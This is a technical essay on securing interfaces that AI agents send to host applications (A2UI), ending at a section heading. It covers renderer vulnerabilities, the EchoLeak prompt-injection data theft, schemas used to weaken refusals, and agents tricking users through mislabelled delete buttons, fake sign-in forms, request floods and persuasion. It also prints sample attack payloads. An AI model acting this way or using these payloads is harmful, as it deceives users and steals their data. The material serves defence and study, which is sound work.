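Even an ordinary JSON object can be awkward to describe as a grammar. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026) prove in *DConstrain* that for some objects with k required fields in any order, a finite automaton needs at least 2ᵏ states, and the size of a context-free grammar also grows exponentially. Ten such fields require at least 1,024 states. A validator avoids this problem by recording which fields have appeared. The problem mainly affects constrained decoders, which often compile the schema in advance.

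### How much of JSON Schema the engines enforce

Geng and colleagues collected about 10,000 real schemas and tested six constrained-decoding engines. They counted how many schemas each engine accepted, and how many of those it produced valid output for in a single run. The table gives their results for two of the collections.

| Engine | Function-call schemas: accepted / valid output | Hard GitHub schemas: accepted / valid output |
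|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100% / 90% | 100% / 13% |
| Guidance | 98% / 96% | 60% / 41% |
| XGrammar | 100% / 93% | 69% / 28% |
| OpenAI | 89% / 89% | 9% / 9% |

OpenAI's row is not directly comparable with the others, because the open-source engines ran with a very small Llama model. It does show a cautious design, since the service refused most of the hard schemas and produced valid output for those it accepted. XGrammar accepted more of the hard schemas than any other engine, but produced valid output for fewer than half of those it accepted. Some of the failures were timeouts, which pose no security risk.

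In a more useful second test, Geng and colleagues checked whether each engine would block examples that the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of features, marks as invalid. XGrammar let invalid examples through in 38 categories and refused to compile schemas in three. Guidance let invalid examples through in one category and refused to compile schemas in 25. Developers can see the problem when an engine refuses a schema, but when it silently ignores a rule, they are left believing in a guarantee they don't have. These engines date from early 2025 and their developers have probably fixed some of the gaps, but a host shouldn't rely on that without running the tests again.

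More recent work has not fully closed the gap. Cao and colleagues' system for diffusion language models, which fill in several tokens at once, compiled 81.4 or 83.3 per cent of the same benchmark's schemas, depending on the model's tokenizer. With the first tokenizer, 13.7 per cent of all schemas failed because they used unsupported features, such as some uses of oneOf (exactly one option must match) and allOf (every part must match). Another 4.8 per cent exceeded the compiler's resource or construction limits. A2UI's draft catalog defines every component with allOf and the choice among components with oneOf. An engine might still handle the catalog because each component has a distinct name, but these limits make A2UI's move away from constrained decoding easier to understand.

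### Does the constraint make answers worse?

A mask removes some of the model's options, which might make its answers worse. Tam and colleagues reported in 2024 that format restrictions reduce performance on reasoning tasks. Will Kurt, who works on structured generation, blamed the reduction on poor prompts and badly designed schemas. Geng and colleagues reused three of the disputed tasks with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found that every engine matched or beat unconstrained output. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 80.1 per cent to between 81.6 and 83.8 per cent. Their schema included a field for reasoning before the answer, so the result doesn't cover formats that require an immediate answer.

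Enforcing a more exact schema can also give better results. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) compared methods on 100 tasks that each came with a schema. Enforcing the full schema worked better than enforcing only JSON syntax, which worked better than no constraint.

Constraints that exclude valid answers can reduce accuracy, however. Some decoders require fields in a fixed order to keep their automata small. When Cao and colleagues removed this requirement on 2,495 function-calling tasks, one diffusion model's accuracy rose from 72.7 to 81.6 per cent and another's from 37.3 to 81.6 per cent. Every output was valid either way. Diffusion models don't write strictly from left to right, so these figures probably overstate the effect for ordinary models.

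Two schemas that accept equivalent data can still lead a model to different answers if their field names differ. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) points out that the model writes each field's name before its value, so the name becomes part of the text that influences the value. People have also misused schemas to weaken a model's refusals.

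*The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small models, seems to summarise the mixed results best. Constraints help when they remove syntax errors without disrupting the model's work on the task, and hurt when they turn a visible formatting failure into a valid but wrong decision. The variant field shows how that harm could happen. The model's most likely choice was "danger", perhaps because the button does something irreversible. A validator would have rejected that word and given the model a chance to add a warning in text. The mask instead produces a "primary" button 60 per cent of the time, and the message passes every later check.

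## What can go wrong inside the trusted renderer?

With a declared vocabulary, the host relies on its own renderer, rather than the browser's sandbox, to respond safely to every valid message.

A2UI's *Renderers (Client Libraries)* compares the protocol to HTML, the agent to a web server, and the renderer to a browser. The comparison also applies to security, because a browser has to display documents from strangers without letting them do anything else. Browser makers employ large security teams and still regularly fix serious flaws. A renderer does much less than a browser, but it may have only a few maintainers.

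A2UI's React, Angular and Lit renderers share much of their code through a library called web_core, so a single mistake or fix can affect all three. A2UI recommends the library to anyone building another web renderer and estimates that rewriting it would take about 3,000 lines. A2UI's guide for renderer developers has checklists for parsing, state, data binding and components, but no item for checking addresses, neutralising markup or limiting size. Renderers for other platforms can have entirely different code. The documentation for Lynx's version of A2UI leaves component implementations and platform capabilities to each runtime, so a host with a website and a phone app may need to examine two renderers.

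The README for A2UI's Lit renderer tells developers to treat any agent outside their direct control, and every interface it sends, as potentially untrusted. The dangers it lists are phishing through imitation of legitimate interfaces, scripts injected through property values, and layouts complex enough to slow down or freeze the client. It also warns that an agent's name or description could carry a prompt injection if the host puts it in its own model's prompt. The README makes developers responsible for sanitising input, isolating embedded content, handling credentials securely and setting browser security policies. This leaves developers with a lot to secure in a format that Google introduced as "safe like data". The README doesn't mention that the shared library may itself be unsafe, which application developers could easily miss.

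### A valid button that ran a script

The flaw known as CVE-2026-10032 was in web_core's openUrl function. In the syntax of version 1.0, an attack would look something like this:

```json
{"id": "details", "component": "Button", "child": "details_label",
 "action": {"functionCall": {"@call": "openUrl",
   "args": {"url": "javascript:alert(document.domain)"}}}}
```

The component and function are in the basic catalog, and the address is a valid URI, so the message passes the schema. The renderer draws an ordinary button with whatever label the agent chose. When the user clicks it, openUrl passes the address to window.open(), the browser function that normally opens a page in a new tab. But browsers run the text after `javascript:` as a program. The program in this example only displays the name of the site it runs on, but an attacker could substitute any other program.

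The program runs in the host's origin, the combination of scheme, domain and port that browsers use to tell sites apart, so it can read the page, change it, and send requests that carry the user's login. On a bank's website, it could try to make a transfer through the same internal requests as the bank's own code. It could try this even if the catalog contained no payment function, because a running program doesn't need the catalog. In the earlier notation, R had grown from opening a web page to nearly everything the site's own code could do for that user.

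According to NVD, the attack needed no unusual configuration because the basic catalog is on by default. Lutra Security's *Arbitrary JavaScript Execution via openUrl in @a2ui/web_core* (2026) includes a copy of the record that lists eleven affected releases of the library, from 0.9.0 to 0.10.1. These are package versions, which differ from the protocol's version numbers. Google reserved the CVE number on 28 May 2026 and published the record on 4 August.

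The record's description gives the flaw's severity as "Critical", but Google scored it 6.1 out of 10, which is Medium under CVSS, a standard formula for rating vulnerabilities. Google rated the possible loss of confidentiality and integrity as high, but the score tends to be lowered by its other inputs, which are that the attacker needs some privileges, the user has to act, and nobody has reported an exploit. OpenCVE's *Arbitrary JavaScript Execution via openUrl in @a2ui/web_core* (2026) adds a second score from an older version of the formula. It is also 6.1, but it is based on low ratings for both losses. A host can't learn much about its own risk from either score, because that risk depends mainly on what a script can do on its pages, which would make the flaw matter far more to a bank than to a site that displays recipes.

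According to SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-10032*, the fix makes openUrl pass an address to window.open() only if it begins with `http:` or `https:`. SentinelOne labels its page as AI-generated and asks readers to verify it, so developers should confirm the fixed release in the project's GitHub advisory, GHSA-72qq-p3r5-f7wq.

A list of permitted schemes is safer than a ban on `javascript:`, because browsers normalize an address before they use it. They ignore case in the scheme and remove tabs and line breaks, so `javascript:` with a tab in the middle still works as a script address but gets past a filter that looks for the exact word. The host should parse the address by the same rules as the browser, check the scheme against the list, and open the parsed result.

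This check removes script addresses, but the agent can still send the user to any website, with private data in the address. Anthropic's *External links* describes a stricter arrangement in the Claude apps, where the user sees the destination and has to confirm it when an embedded interface asks to open a web address. Claude can also refuse some requests before the user sees them. The developers of a connector (an outside service linked to Claude) can declare HTTPS origins that skip the confirmation. A host that opened only the origins on such a list could guarantee where links lead. Confirmation works only if the user reads the address and recognises a bad one, and a refusal by the model only makes a bad link less likely to open.

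### Links and markup inside text

Paperclip, an open-source application for managing teams of AI agents, had a similar flaw in how it displayed Markdown. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Paperclipai/Ui package* (2026) traces the flaw to a single setting in react-markdown, the library Paperclip used to display Markdown. By default, react-markdown removes `javascript:` and other dangerous addresses from links, but Paperclip's developers replaced that default with a function that returned every address unchanged. Their own link component then put the address straight into the page.

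The same component displayed comments, chat threads, approvals and agent details, so any logged-in member of a company could plant a dangerous link in text that colleagues would read. An A2UI host could make the same mistake with the Markdown in a Text component. Its developers might adopt a safe Markdown library and later change a setting to support, for example, links that open their own app. That would enlarge R without any change to the schema or the agent's messages.

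A model can also write the hostile markup. Ecosyste.ms' *Open WebUI Stored Cross-Site Scripting Vulnerability* describes a 2024 flaw in Open WebUI, a chat interface that organisations run on their own servers. An attacker could prompt the model to produce output that ran as JavaScript in the page.

Developers can also write a correct check but not apply it everywhere. Open WebUI normally accepted profile pictures in only four image formats, but GitLab's *GHSA-3wgj-c2hg-vm6q* (2026) reports that pictures imported when a user signed in through another service skipped the check. An attacker could supply an SVG image, which can contain scripts. For the same reason, A2UI's address check belongs inside openUrl, which handles both literal addresses and data paths.

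### Images that send data out

An attack through an image can work without a script or a click. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and files. The attacker sent the user an email with hidden instructions, worded as if for a human reader so that Microsoft's injection detector would miss them. When the user later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieved the email along with private documents. The instructions were for Copilot to put the most sensitive information it had into an image address.

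Copilot's software removed outside links and images written in the usual Markdown form, but it missed a less common form that puts the address on a separate line. The browser then automatically tried to load the image. Microsoft had restricted images to a list of its own domains, which should have stopped the request from reaching the attacker. However, a Microsoft Teams service on one of those domains would fetch any address it received, so it passed the request on with the private data still in the address. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and said it had affected no customers.

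Better training might have stopped the several EchoLeak steps that involved a model, but in the last steps, ordinary software fetched a URL because it was given as an image's source. A2UI's media components carry the same risk. Version 1.0 adds a preview image for videos, and a host that restricts the other URL fields could easily overlook the new one, `posterUrl`.

Some hosts load outside media through a proxy, a server of their own that fetches the file for the user. The proxy hides the user's network address from the outside server, and it can check the file's type and size. But it still requests the URL the agent wrote, so an attacker receives any data in that URL. The proxy also creates a new risk, because an agent might make it request pages that only computers inside the company can reach. To prevent the data leak, the proxy has to refuse URLs that the agent composed, for example by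 accepting only registered images. A host that permits new URLs from a trusted domain should first check that nothing on that domain forwards requests elsewhere.

### A bridge that trusted the wrong pages

The renderer also has to check where a message came from. OpenClaw, an open-source personal AI assistant, has an iPhone app that displays A2UI interfaces in an embedded web page. A bridge carries requests from that page to the app, so clicking a button can start an agent run. According to OSV's *GHSA-4p4f-fc8q-84m3* (2026), the bridge also trusted ordinary pages from the local network before version 2026.4.2. If the app loaded an attacker's page from that network, the page could start agent runs in the user's active session.

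This flaw, CVE-2026-41398, had limited effects. The attacker could add unwanted material to the session and use up the owner's budget, but the demonstration did not reach owner-only actions or run programs on the host machine. The severity scores again depend on the scorer's assumptions about the attack. The GitHub advisory that OSV reproduces gives 6.9, assuming an attack over any network with no user action. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.4.2* gives 2.1, assuming an attacker on a nearby network, particular conditions and some user action.

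OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw by accepting actions only from the app's own interface pages. A stricter catalog would not have helped, because the catalog limits what an agent can draw and the attacker's page didn't need to draw anything from it. A host therefore has to check the sender on every channel that can cause an action, including channels from the interface back to the application.

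### Data that became code while the server decoded it

The most serious of these cases happened outside agent software. React is a widely used library for building web interfaces, and its Server Components feature lets part of an interface run on the web server. The browser and server exchange structured messages in React's own data format. On 3 December 2025, React's developers disclosed CVE-2025-55182, a flaw in how the server decoded those messages. An attacker who could reach the server could run programs on it without logging in. The flaw received the maximum CVSS severity score of 10, and attacks began within days.

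React's format lets one part of a message refer to a property of another part. The decoder followed these references without checking that the property belonged to the data. In JavaScript, nearly every object inherits properties that its author did not write. One of them, `constructor`, leads in two steps to a function that turns a string into a program. An attacker could therefore run code by referring to the right inherited properties, even though no field in the format was meant to hold a program.

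Trusted code on React's server interpreted names and paths sent by an untrusted browser, and a trusted A2UI renderer does the same with messages from an untrusted agent. A2UI's updateDataModel message can write to any path in the data model and creates the path if it does not exist. If a JavaScript renderer followed the path `/__proto__/isAdmin` with ordinary property access, it could add an isAdmin value that nearly every object on the page would inherit, including those the host uses to decide what the user may do.

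Function names carry a related risk. Version 1.0 of A2UI lists a catalog's functions in an object keyed by name for quick lookup. If a renderer looked up the name `constructor` in an ordinary JavaScript object, it would find an inherited function that isn't in the catalog. Developers can remove both risks by storing data and functions in a structure whose lookups ignore inherited properties, such as JavaScript's Map. Renderers in languages without this kind of inheritance don't have this problem.

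### Small messages that create enormous layouts

A valid message can also make the renderer do too much work. A2UI lets a container repeat one component for every item in a list, which is useful for showing search results. The repeated component can itself be a container that goes through the same list again:

```json
{"id": "root", "component": "Column",
 "children": {"path": "/items", "componentId": "a"}}
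{"id": "a", "component": "Column",
 "children": {"path": "/items", "componentId": "b"}}
{"id": "b", "component": "Column",
 "children": {"path": "/items", "componentId": "c"}}
{"id": "c", "component": "Text", "text": "x"}
```

If /items has 100 entries, the renderer creates 100 copies of a, 10,000 copies of b and a million copies of c. In general, d nested templates over a list of n items produce nᵈ copies of the innermost component. The components and the list together take up less than a kilobyte, and the layout is only four levels deep, so a limit on message size or nesting would have to be very strict to prevent this. The host needs to limit the total number of components, and the renderer should count them as it creates them and stop at the limit.

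A depth limit is useful against loops. If a Column lists itself as a child, a renderer that follows the reference without checking will never finish. Limiting how often an agent may send updates also helps, since each update can make the renderer redraw part of the screen.

The basic catalog's regex function can freeze a page with even less data. The agent supplies a pattern, and the renderer tests a value against it, usually with JavaScript's standard matcher, which tries alternatives one after another. If the pattern is `^(a+)+$` and the value is thirty a's followed by a b, there are more than 500 million ways to divide the a's into groups, and the matcher may try them all before it fails. Each extra a doubles the work. A host can avoid this by using a matcher whose running time grows only in proportion to the value's length, or by offering fixed checks instead of regex.

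These attacks steal nothing, but the user can lose unsaved work if the page freezes. The renderer often shares a page with the rest of the application, so the whole application may stop responding.

### Which defences remove a failure, and which contain it?

A defence removes a class of failure if no message can cause it while the defence works correctly. It contains a failure if the failure can still happen but the attacker gains less from it.

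| Failure | Defence | Effect | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script in a link | List of permitted address schemes | Removes | Links to hostile websites |
| Markup in a label | Text-only properties | Removes | Misleading words |
| Data in an image address | Registered images only | Removes | A few bits in the choice of image |
| Data in an image address | Proxy that accepts any address | Contains | The leak itself |
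| Outside page using the bridge | Exact check of the sender's origin | Removes | Attacks through a trusted page |
| Inherited properties | Storage without inheritance | Removes | Other decoding errors |
| Enormous layouts | Limit on total components | Removes | Many layouts just under the limit |
| Script that gets past the renderer | Content Security Policy | Contains | Whatever the policy permits |
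| Unsafe text passed to the page | Trusted Types | Mostly contains | Errors in the approved code |

A schema can declare a property text-only, but the renderer's code must also treat it as text. A web page can insert a value as text or use innerHTML, which interprets it as markup. If the renderer always inserts labels as text, a label that contains a script tag shows the tag's characters on the screen. The host can't use bold text or links in that property, but this matters little for a payment form.

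The last two rows list browser features that act when the renderer makes a mistake. With a Content Security Policy (CSP), the host's server tells the browser where a page may get scripts, images and other content. A policy that permits only scripts from the host's own files also blocks scripts written directly into the page, including `javascript:` addresses. Such a policy should have stopped the openUrl attack even with the unfixed library, and SentinelOne recommends one as a workaround.

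Many sites weaken their Content Security Policy (CSP) with the `unsafe-inline` setting because older code depends on scripts in the page. That setting can let `javascript:` addresses run again. CSP also doesn't control where ordinary links lead, so it can't stop a link from sending out data in its address when a user opens it. It can restrict images to a list of domains, but EchoLeak got around such a list.

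When a host turns on Trusted Types, innerHTML and similar functions reject ordinary strings and accept only special values created by policies, which are a few pieces of code that the host's developers have approved. If a developer accidentally passes an agent's text to innerHTML, the browser throws an error instead of inserting the text. Reviewers can then concentrate on the policies rather than search the whole application for unsafe uses. But the browser can't check whether a policy makes its input safe, so it would accept one that returned its input unchanged, as Paperclip's address function did.

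Both features belong to the browser, so a renderer that draws native components in a phone app can't use them and depends more on the defences in the upper part of the table. The address problem also takes other forms on phones, where an address may start a call, open a text message or launch another app. A fix may take longer to reach users too, because they have to install an update, whereas a website's operator can change its CSP for everyone at once.

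## Can a valid interface still deceive the user or expose data?

Suppose the host has fixed every renderer flaw, so that links open only web pages, labels stay plain text, and nothing runs except the functions in the catalog. An agent can still send this button:

```json
{"id": "invoice", "component": "Button", "child": "invoice_label",
 "action": {"event": {"name": "delete_account"}}}
{"id": "invoice_label", "component": "Text", "text": "View invoice"}
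```

A "View invoice" button that calls delete_account passes the schema, like the "Approve" button that deleted an account. No schema rule could check whether the label fairly describes the action, because that depends on what the words mean.

The harm depends on who controls the agent. A malicious operator receives the event on its own server, where a program could delete any account the operator holds without a click. The mismatch matters more when an honest operator's model has followed an injected instruction. On an AG2 server with a registered delete_account function, the click would delete the account, and the log would show that the user had clicked.

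A password form needs only a Text, a TextField and a Button. The agent writes "Your session has expired, please sign in again", labels the field "Password", and puts the field's path in the button's event. When the user clicks the button, the renderer sends the password to the agent. Any catalog with these three components lets the agent ask for anything and receive the answer, even if none of the catalog's functions is dangerous. According to A2UI's *Handling User Actions*, the agent's software usually turns an event into a hidden query for the model. The password would then be in the prompt, and further injected instructions could direct the model to send it elsewhere with the agent's tools.

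When sendDataModel is on, ordinary chat messages also include the surface's data, so a user may expose it without clicking anything. If someone types a card number, becomes suspicious and asks the agent "Why do you need this?", that message includes the card number.

Uddin and Hajira describe two more attacks. In one, a dashboard widget that should show an aggregate figure takes its value from internal.salary_band instead, while the layout looks the same. In the other, the agent rearranges an approval screen so that approval happens before the form has collected the required information.

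### Detecting deceptive messages

Uddin and Hajira generated 4,000 messages in their own A2UI-like format to test whether software could recognise malicious ones before the renderer draws them. The 3,000 benign messages cover five kinds of application, such as booking and analytics. Their generator made each of the 1,000 malicious ones by altering a benign message in one of five ways.

| Attack | Messages | What the generator changed | How well the best detector did |
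|---|---|---|---|
| Layout abuse | 75 | Added 6 to 12 nested containers and 15 to 40 filler components | Caught every one in the test |
| Phishing | 232 | Added fields for passwords or card details | Reliable |
| Data leakage | 228 | Pointed a display at internal data | Good if the data's name contained a listed word such as "secret" |
| Workflow anomaly | 258 | Reordered approvals or marked items "approved without review" | Middling |
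| Manipulative interface | 207 | Put a harmless label on a destructive button | Worst |

They reduced each message to 18 numbers. Eight describe the component tree (such as its size and depth), five the wording and other properties, three the data bindings, and two the timing. They trained three detectors on 3,200 messages and tested them on the other 800. Isolation Forest flags unusual messages and requires no labels. The autoencoder trains only on benign messages and flags any message it reconstructs badly. Random Forest trains on labelled benign and malicious messages. It did best, catching 148 of the 200 malicious messages and wrongly flagging 3 of the 600 benign ones.

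Much of that success comes from the message's structure. Random Forest reached an F1 score of 0.772 with only the eight structural numbers, 0.691 with only the wording group, 0.642 with only the bindings, and 0.843 with all 18. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The generator made its phishing messages by adding fields to a finished form, which made the form larger than usual. An attacker who designs a short sign-in form from scratch would avoid that difference in size.

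The label attack exposes a different weakness. One of the 18 numbers is the share of components that are buttons pairing a harmless-sounding label with a risky action. One such button gives a value of 0.05 among 20 components and 0.025 among 40, so an attacker can hide it by adding more components. Uddin and Hajira suggest examining each component separately, which should help.

The researchers acknowledge other limits. All the data is synthetic, they used a single split between training and test data, and no attacker tried to evade the detectors. An attacker who knows the list of sensitive words can avoid them by asking for "the phrase you use to sign in". The figure of 148 in 200 therefore describes attacks that the researchers wrote themselves, and a system in real use could do much worse.

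### How many alarms would be true?

A quarter of the test messages were malicious, which is far more than a working host would expect. Suppose the real share is 1 in 1,000. Of a million messages, 1,000 are malicious, and Random Forest catches 740 of them. It also raises a false alarm on 0.5 per cent of the 999,000 benign messages, or 4,995. The share of alarms that are true is

740 / (740 + 4,995) ≈ 13%.

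The other two detectors do far worse on the same assumption. The false-alarm count for Isolation Forest follows from its published precision.

| Detector | Attacks caught, of 200 | False alarms, of 600 | True alarms at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | 87 | 28 | 0.9% |
| Autoencoder | 147 | 39 | 1.1% |
| Random Forest | 148 | 3 | 13% |

Three false alarms are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.5 per cent, so between about 5 and 40 per cent of alarms would be real.

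Whether 13 per cent is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. A security team that reviews every alarm would read nearly seven harmless messages for each attack. If an alarm only makes the host ask for an extra confirmation, one interruption in 200 benign messages may be acceptable. The 260 attacks that raise no alarm are the larger problem. Uddin and Hajira report that most of these are false labels and some are data leaks.

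### Taking the label away from the agent

If a host's developers know that delete_account is dangerous, they can write its label themselves instead of having the host estimate whether the agent's label is honest. The catalog could offer a DeleteAccountButton with no label field, whose code always shows "Delete account" and always sends the same event. For a payment, the host's code would also show the payee and amount from the event it is about to send. No message the agent could produce would then give these actions a false label, at least on the screen.

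Version 1.0 of A2UI leaves a gap here for people who use screen readers. Every component accepts accessibility settings, including those whose catalog entry has no label:

```json
{"id": "close", "component": "DeleteAccountButton",
 "accessibility": {"label": "View invoice"}}
```

A2UI's specification requires an explicit accessibility label to override the default that the renderer would infer from the visible text. If an agent gives a component the visible text "Delete account" and the accessibility label "View invoice", a renderer that follows this rule shows "Delete account" to a sighted user and makes a screen reader announce "View invoice". The host can prevent this mismatch by ignoring the agent's accessibility label on consequential components, but this departs from the specification.

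The agent can also add text that misrepresents what a button with a fixed label does. A Text component above the button might read "To see your invoice, press Delete account. This removes only the old copy." Placement rules can keep such text out of the button's panel, but not out of a chat window or another surface.

The host also has to control the action behind a button. If the click is sent to the agent's server, a host that labels the button "View invoice" can't guarantee what another company's server will do. A reliable label then has to come from the operator's developers, who wrote the function.

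### Confirming where the agent can't draw

Operating systems had defenses against fake screens long before language models existed. On some Windows computers, users press Ctrl+Alt+Delete before they sign in. Windows itself handles that key combination, so an ordinary program imitating the sign-in screen can't respond to it. Security engineers call this a trusted path, a connection between the user and trusted code that untrusted software can't alter or imitate.

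A related rule from digital signatures, "what you see is what you sign", requires that the signer see exactly what the signature covers. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, point out that this fails whenever a party that gains from a mismatch controls the display. With agents, that party is often the agent itself, because it writes the question the user answers.

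For a host, the rule has three parts. The host must compute the card it displays from the action itself, not from the agent's description of it. Two different actions must never produce the same card. The host must then carry out exactly the action the card was computed from. A card that shows the payee and amount but omits that the payment repeats every month breaks the second part. European payment rules apply part of this idea by tying each authentication code to the amount and payee, so that changing either makes the code invalid.

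The third condition needs care in A2UI because the agent can change the data behind an event's paths at any time. If the host shows "Pay Alice $50", waits for approval, and only then looks up the payee, the agent can substitute another payee before the lookup. The host should look up every value once, then show and send those same values.

In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) built these ideas into an experimental browser that an agent operates. One test page has a button marked "Save draft" that actually transfers 5,000 to a stranger. A confirmation based on the button's label would describe the action as saving a draft. Their card reads the recipient and amount from the form, displays them in the browser's own controls, where the page can't draw, and checks them again as the request leaves. Across 24 scenarios, attacks succeeded 68 to 100 per cent of the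 time without the card, depending on the model, and never with it. The agent completed 78 per cent of legitimate tasks. But the approver was a program that denied anything suspicious on the card, so the result shows that the card contained the necessary facts but leaves open whether people would notice them.

Kodathala and colleagues' study has a similar limitation, as it used 15 language models as approvers. The models caught 30 per cent of attacks when they read the agent's description and 98 per cent when they read a card generated from the actual call. They also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. Moving the confirmation to a second device brought no measurable improvement over a trusted display on the same device.

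Even if the host shows a trusted confirmation, the agent can draw a fake one in its own area. Clicking the fake approves nothing, since the host acts only on its own confirmation, but the agent can still use the fake to collect a password. Signing users in with passkeys reduces this risk, because users have no password to type and a passkey's signature works only for the site that registered it. The agent can still ask for card numbers and private facts. Users also can't easily tell where the agent's area ends if it can fill a phone's whole screen, or if the host lets the Modal component cover the entire application.

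The agent can also try to talk the user into approving an accurate card. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026), a June preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert humans in text conversation.

### Showing who sent each surface

When several agents share a screen, the host can draw a border around each surface, labeled with the name of the agent that created it. The host should choose the name, or a malicious agent will call itself "Account security". A2UI already advises an orchestrator (a program that routes work among several agents) to record which agent owns each surface, so that clicks go to the right agent. The host can use the same record to label the border.

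The name shown on a surface has to stay correct as the surface changes. A2UI's specification lets an agent with permission update a surface it did not create, so the host has to check every update against its record. Otherwise, a weather agent could rewrite a form that still carries a bank's name.

Even a correct name identifies only the sender. If a hostile web page has injected instructions into the bank's own agent, the border will still correctly name the bank. Users may also ignore the border. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised, and only 24 per cent of those who received a one-time warning at the start noticed it.

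### Limiting what a binding can reach

The salary attack works in a system where an interface can name any data source available to the application. In A2UI, a path can refer only to data in the surface's own data model. An agent can write the path /internal/salary_band, but the path resolves to nothing. This is guaranteed for every message, as long as the host doesn't copy internal records into the data model.

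A host can undo the schema's protection by adding a custom component. If developers add a chart that takes a database field name, they should restrict that name to a short list and check that the current user may see the field. The agent can still put the caption "Average salary" above one person's pay, because a list of permitted data doesn't control what the agent writes about it.

Data can also leak between agents when an orchestrator relays their messages. A2UI's specification says of sendDataModel that "Data cannot leak to other agents", because the renderer sends each data model only to the agent that created the surface. But an orchestrator between the renderer and the agents receives the data for all the surfaces. A2UI's guide warns that a weather agent could read a banking form if the orchestrator doesn't remove other agents' data before passing a message on. The specification's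 claim is true only if the orchestrator does this correctly, so the orchestrator belongs in the trusted computing base. Restricting bindings can't control where an agent sends data it has legitimately received, which is a problem for information-flow control.

The reordered approval is simpler to fix. The program that records approvals should refuse an approval until the required information has been supplied, whatever order the screen used. Someone could still supply false information, but the agent could no longer skip the step.

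### How carefully do people review requests?

AG-UI is an open protocol for streaming events between an agent and an application, and it can carry A2UI messages. Under AG-UI's draft 1.0 specification, which its developers have not ratified, an application "SHOULD obtain explicit user consent" before it executes tool calls with side effects. "SHOULD" permits exceptions for a good reason, so an application can sometimes conform without asking, but it must not present an action as user-approved when the user did not approve it. The draft also requires applications to validate what they act on. According to the draft, the protocol can't enforce these principles. In its AG-UI guidance, Microsoft notes that the protocol has no built-in authorization and advises developers to add approval workflows for high-risk tools.

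An application can easily break the rule against false claims of approval by treating a click as approval. If a button labeled "View invoice" triggers a delete_account event, the user who clicks it has caused the event but hasn't approved deleting the account. An application can truthfully claim that the user approved an action only if it controlled the words the user saw, and it should store those words with the event.

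An approval card may be accurate and still not tell the user enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The approval card correctly shows the tool, file name and recipient, but it doesn't show where the file's contents came from.

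They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and divided them among four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

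More information clearly seems to help. The evidence that arranging it helps further is weak, since the adjusted difference between the last two rows is 7.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even with the best prompt, volunteers let through nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. They had nothing else to do, and on average half the requests they saw were unsafe, so people at work would probably do worse. The experiment also assumed that the software had found the consequence, but in a separate test the monitor that supplies it detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations.

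People who are busy with a task rarely look for deception. In Li and colleagues' experiment, 8.6 per cent of participants noticed something wrong when the only protection was the initial warning, and 25 per cent did when an alert interrupted them at the suspicious output. Both figures are low, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper gives different group sizes in its text and its results table.

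Reports from everyday use suggest that many people stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents that work with files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that didn't explain the effect. Approving `python3 setup.py`, for example, permits whatever the script contains. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reviews because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. A host that uses past approvals to decide which requests to skip may therefore treat approvals given out of fatigue as real permission.

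However, automatic approval isn't always careless. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have been watching the work as a whole instead of each step. That works better for a coding task that the user can undo than for a payment.

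An agent can also exploit the user's fatigue by asking repeatedly. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, floods of requests got past a modelled human approver 45 to 60 per cent of the time, even with the trusted card and limits on requests in place. The host can cap the number of pending requests, merge duplicates and stop accepting requests after several refusals, but protection still depends on the user's attention to each request that gets through.

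Hosts can ask for confirmation less often by reserving it for actions that are hard to reverse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. Operator's refusals depended partly on the model's behaviour. With a declared vocabulary, the host can enforce a refusal by leaving the function out of the catalog, so no wording on the screen can persuade a user to approve it.

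## Is a catalog the same thing as a set of capabilities?

A host grants an agent some authority by listing a payment function in its catalog, and withholds that authority by leaving the function out. Operating-system designers have studied how to grant authority in small pieces since the 1960s. Many of them settled on the capability, an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it. A catalog entry usually specifies less than a capability, since it lets the agent name an action, such as pay, but often lets the agent choose whom to pay.

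### Least privilege

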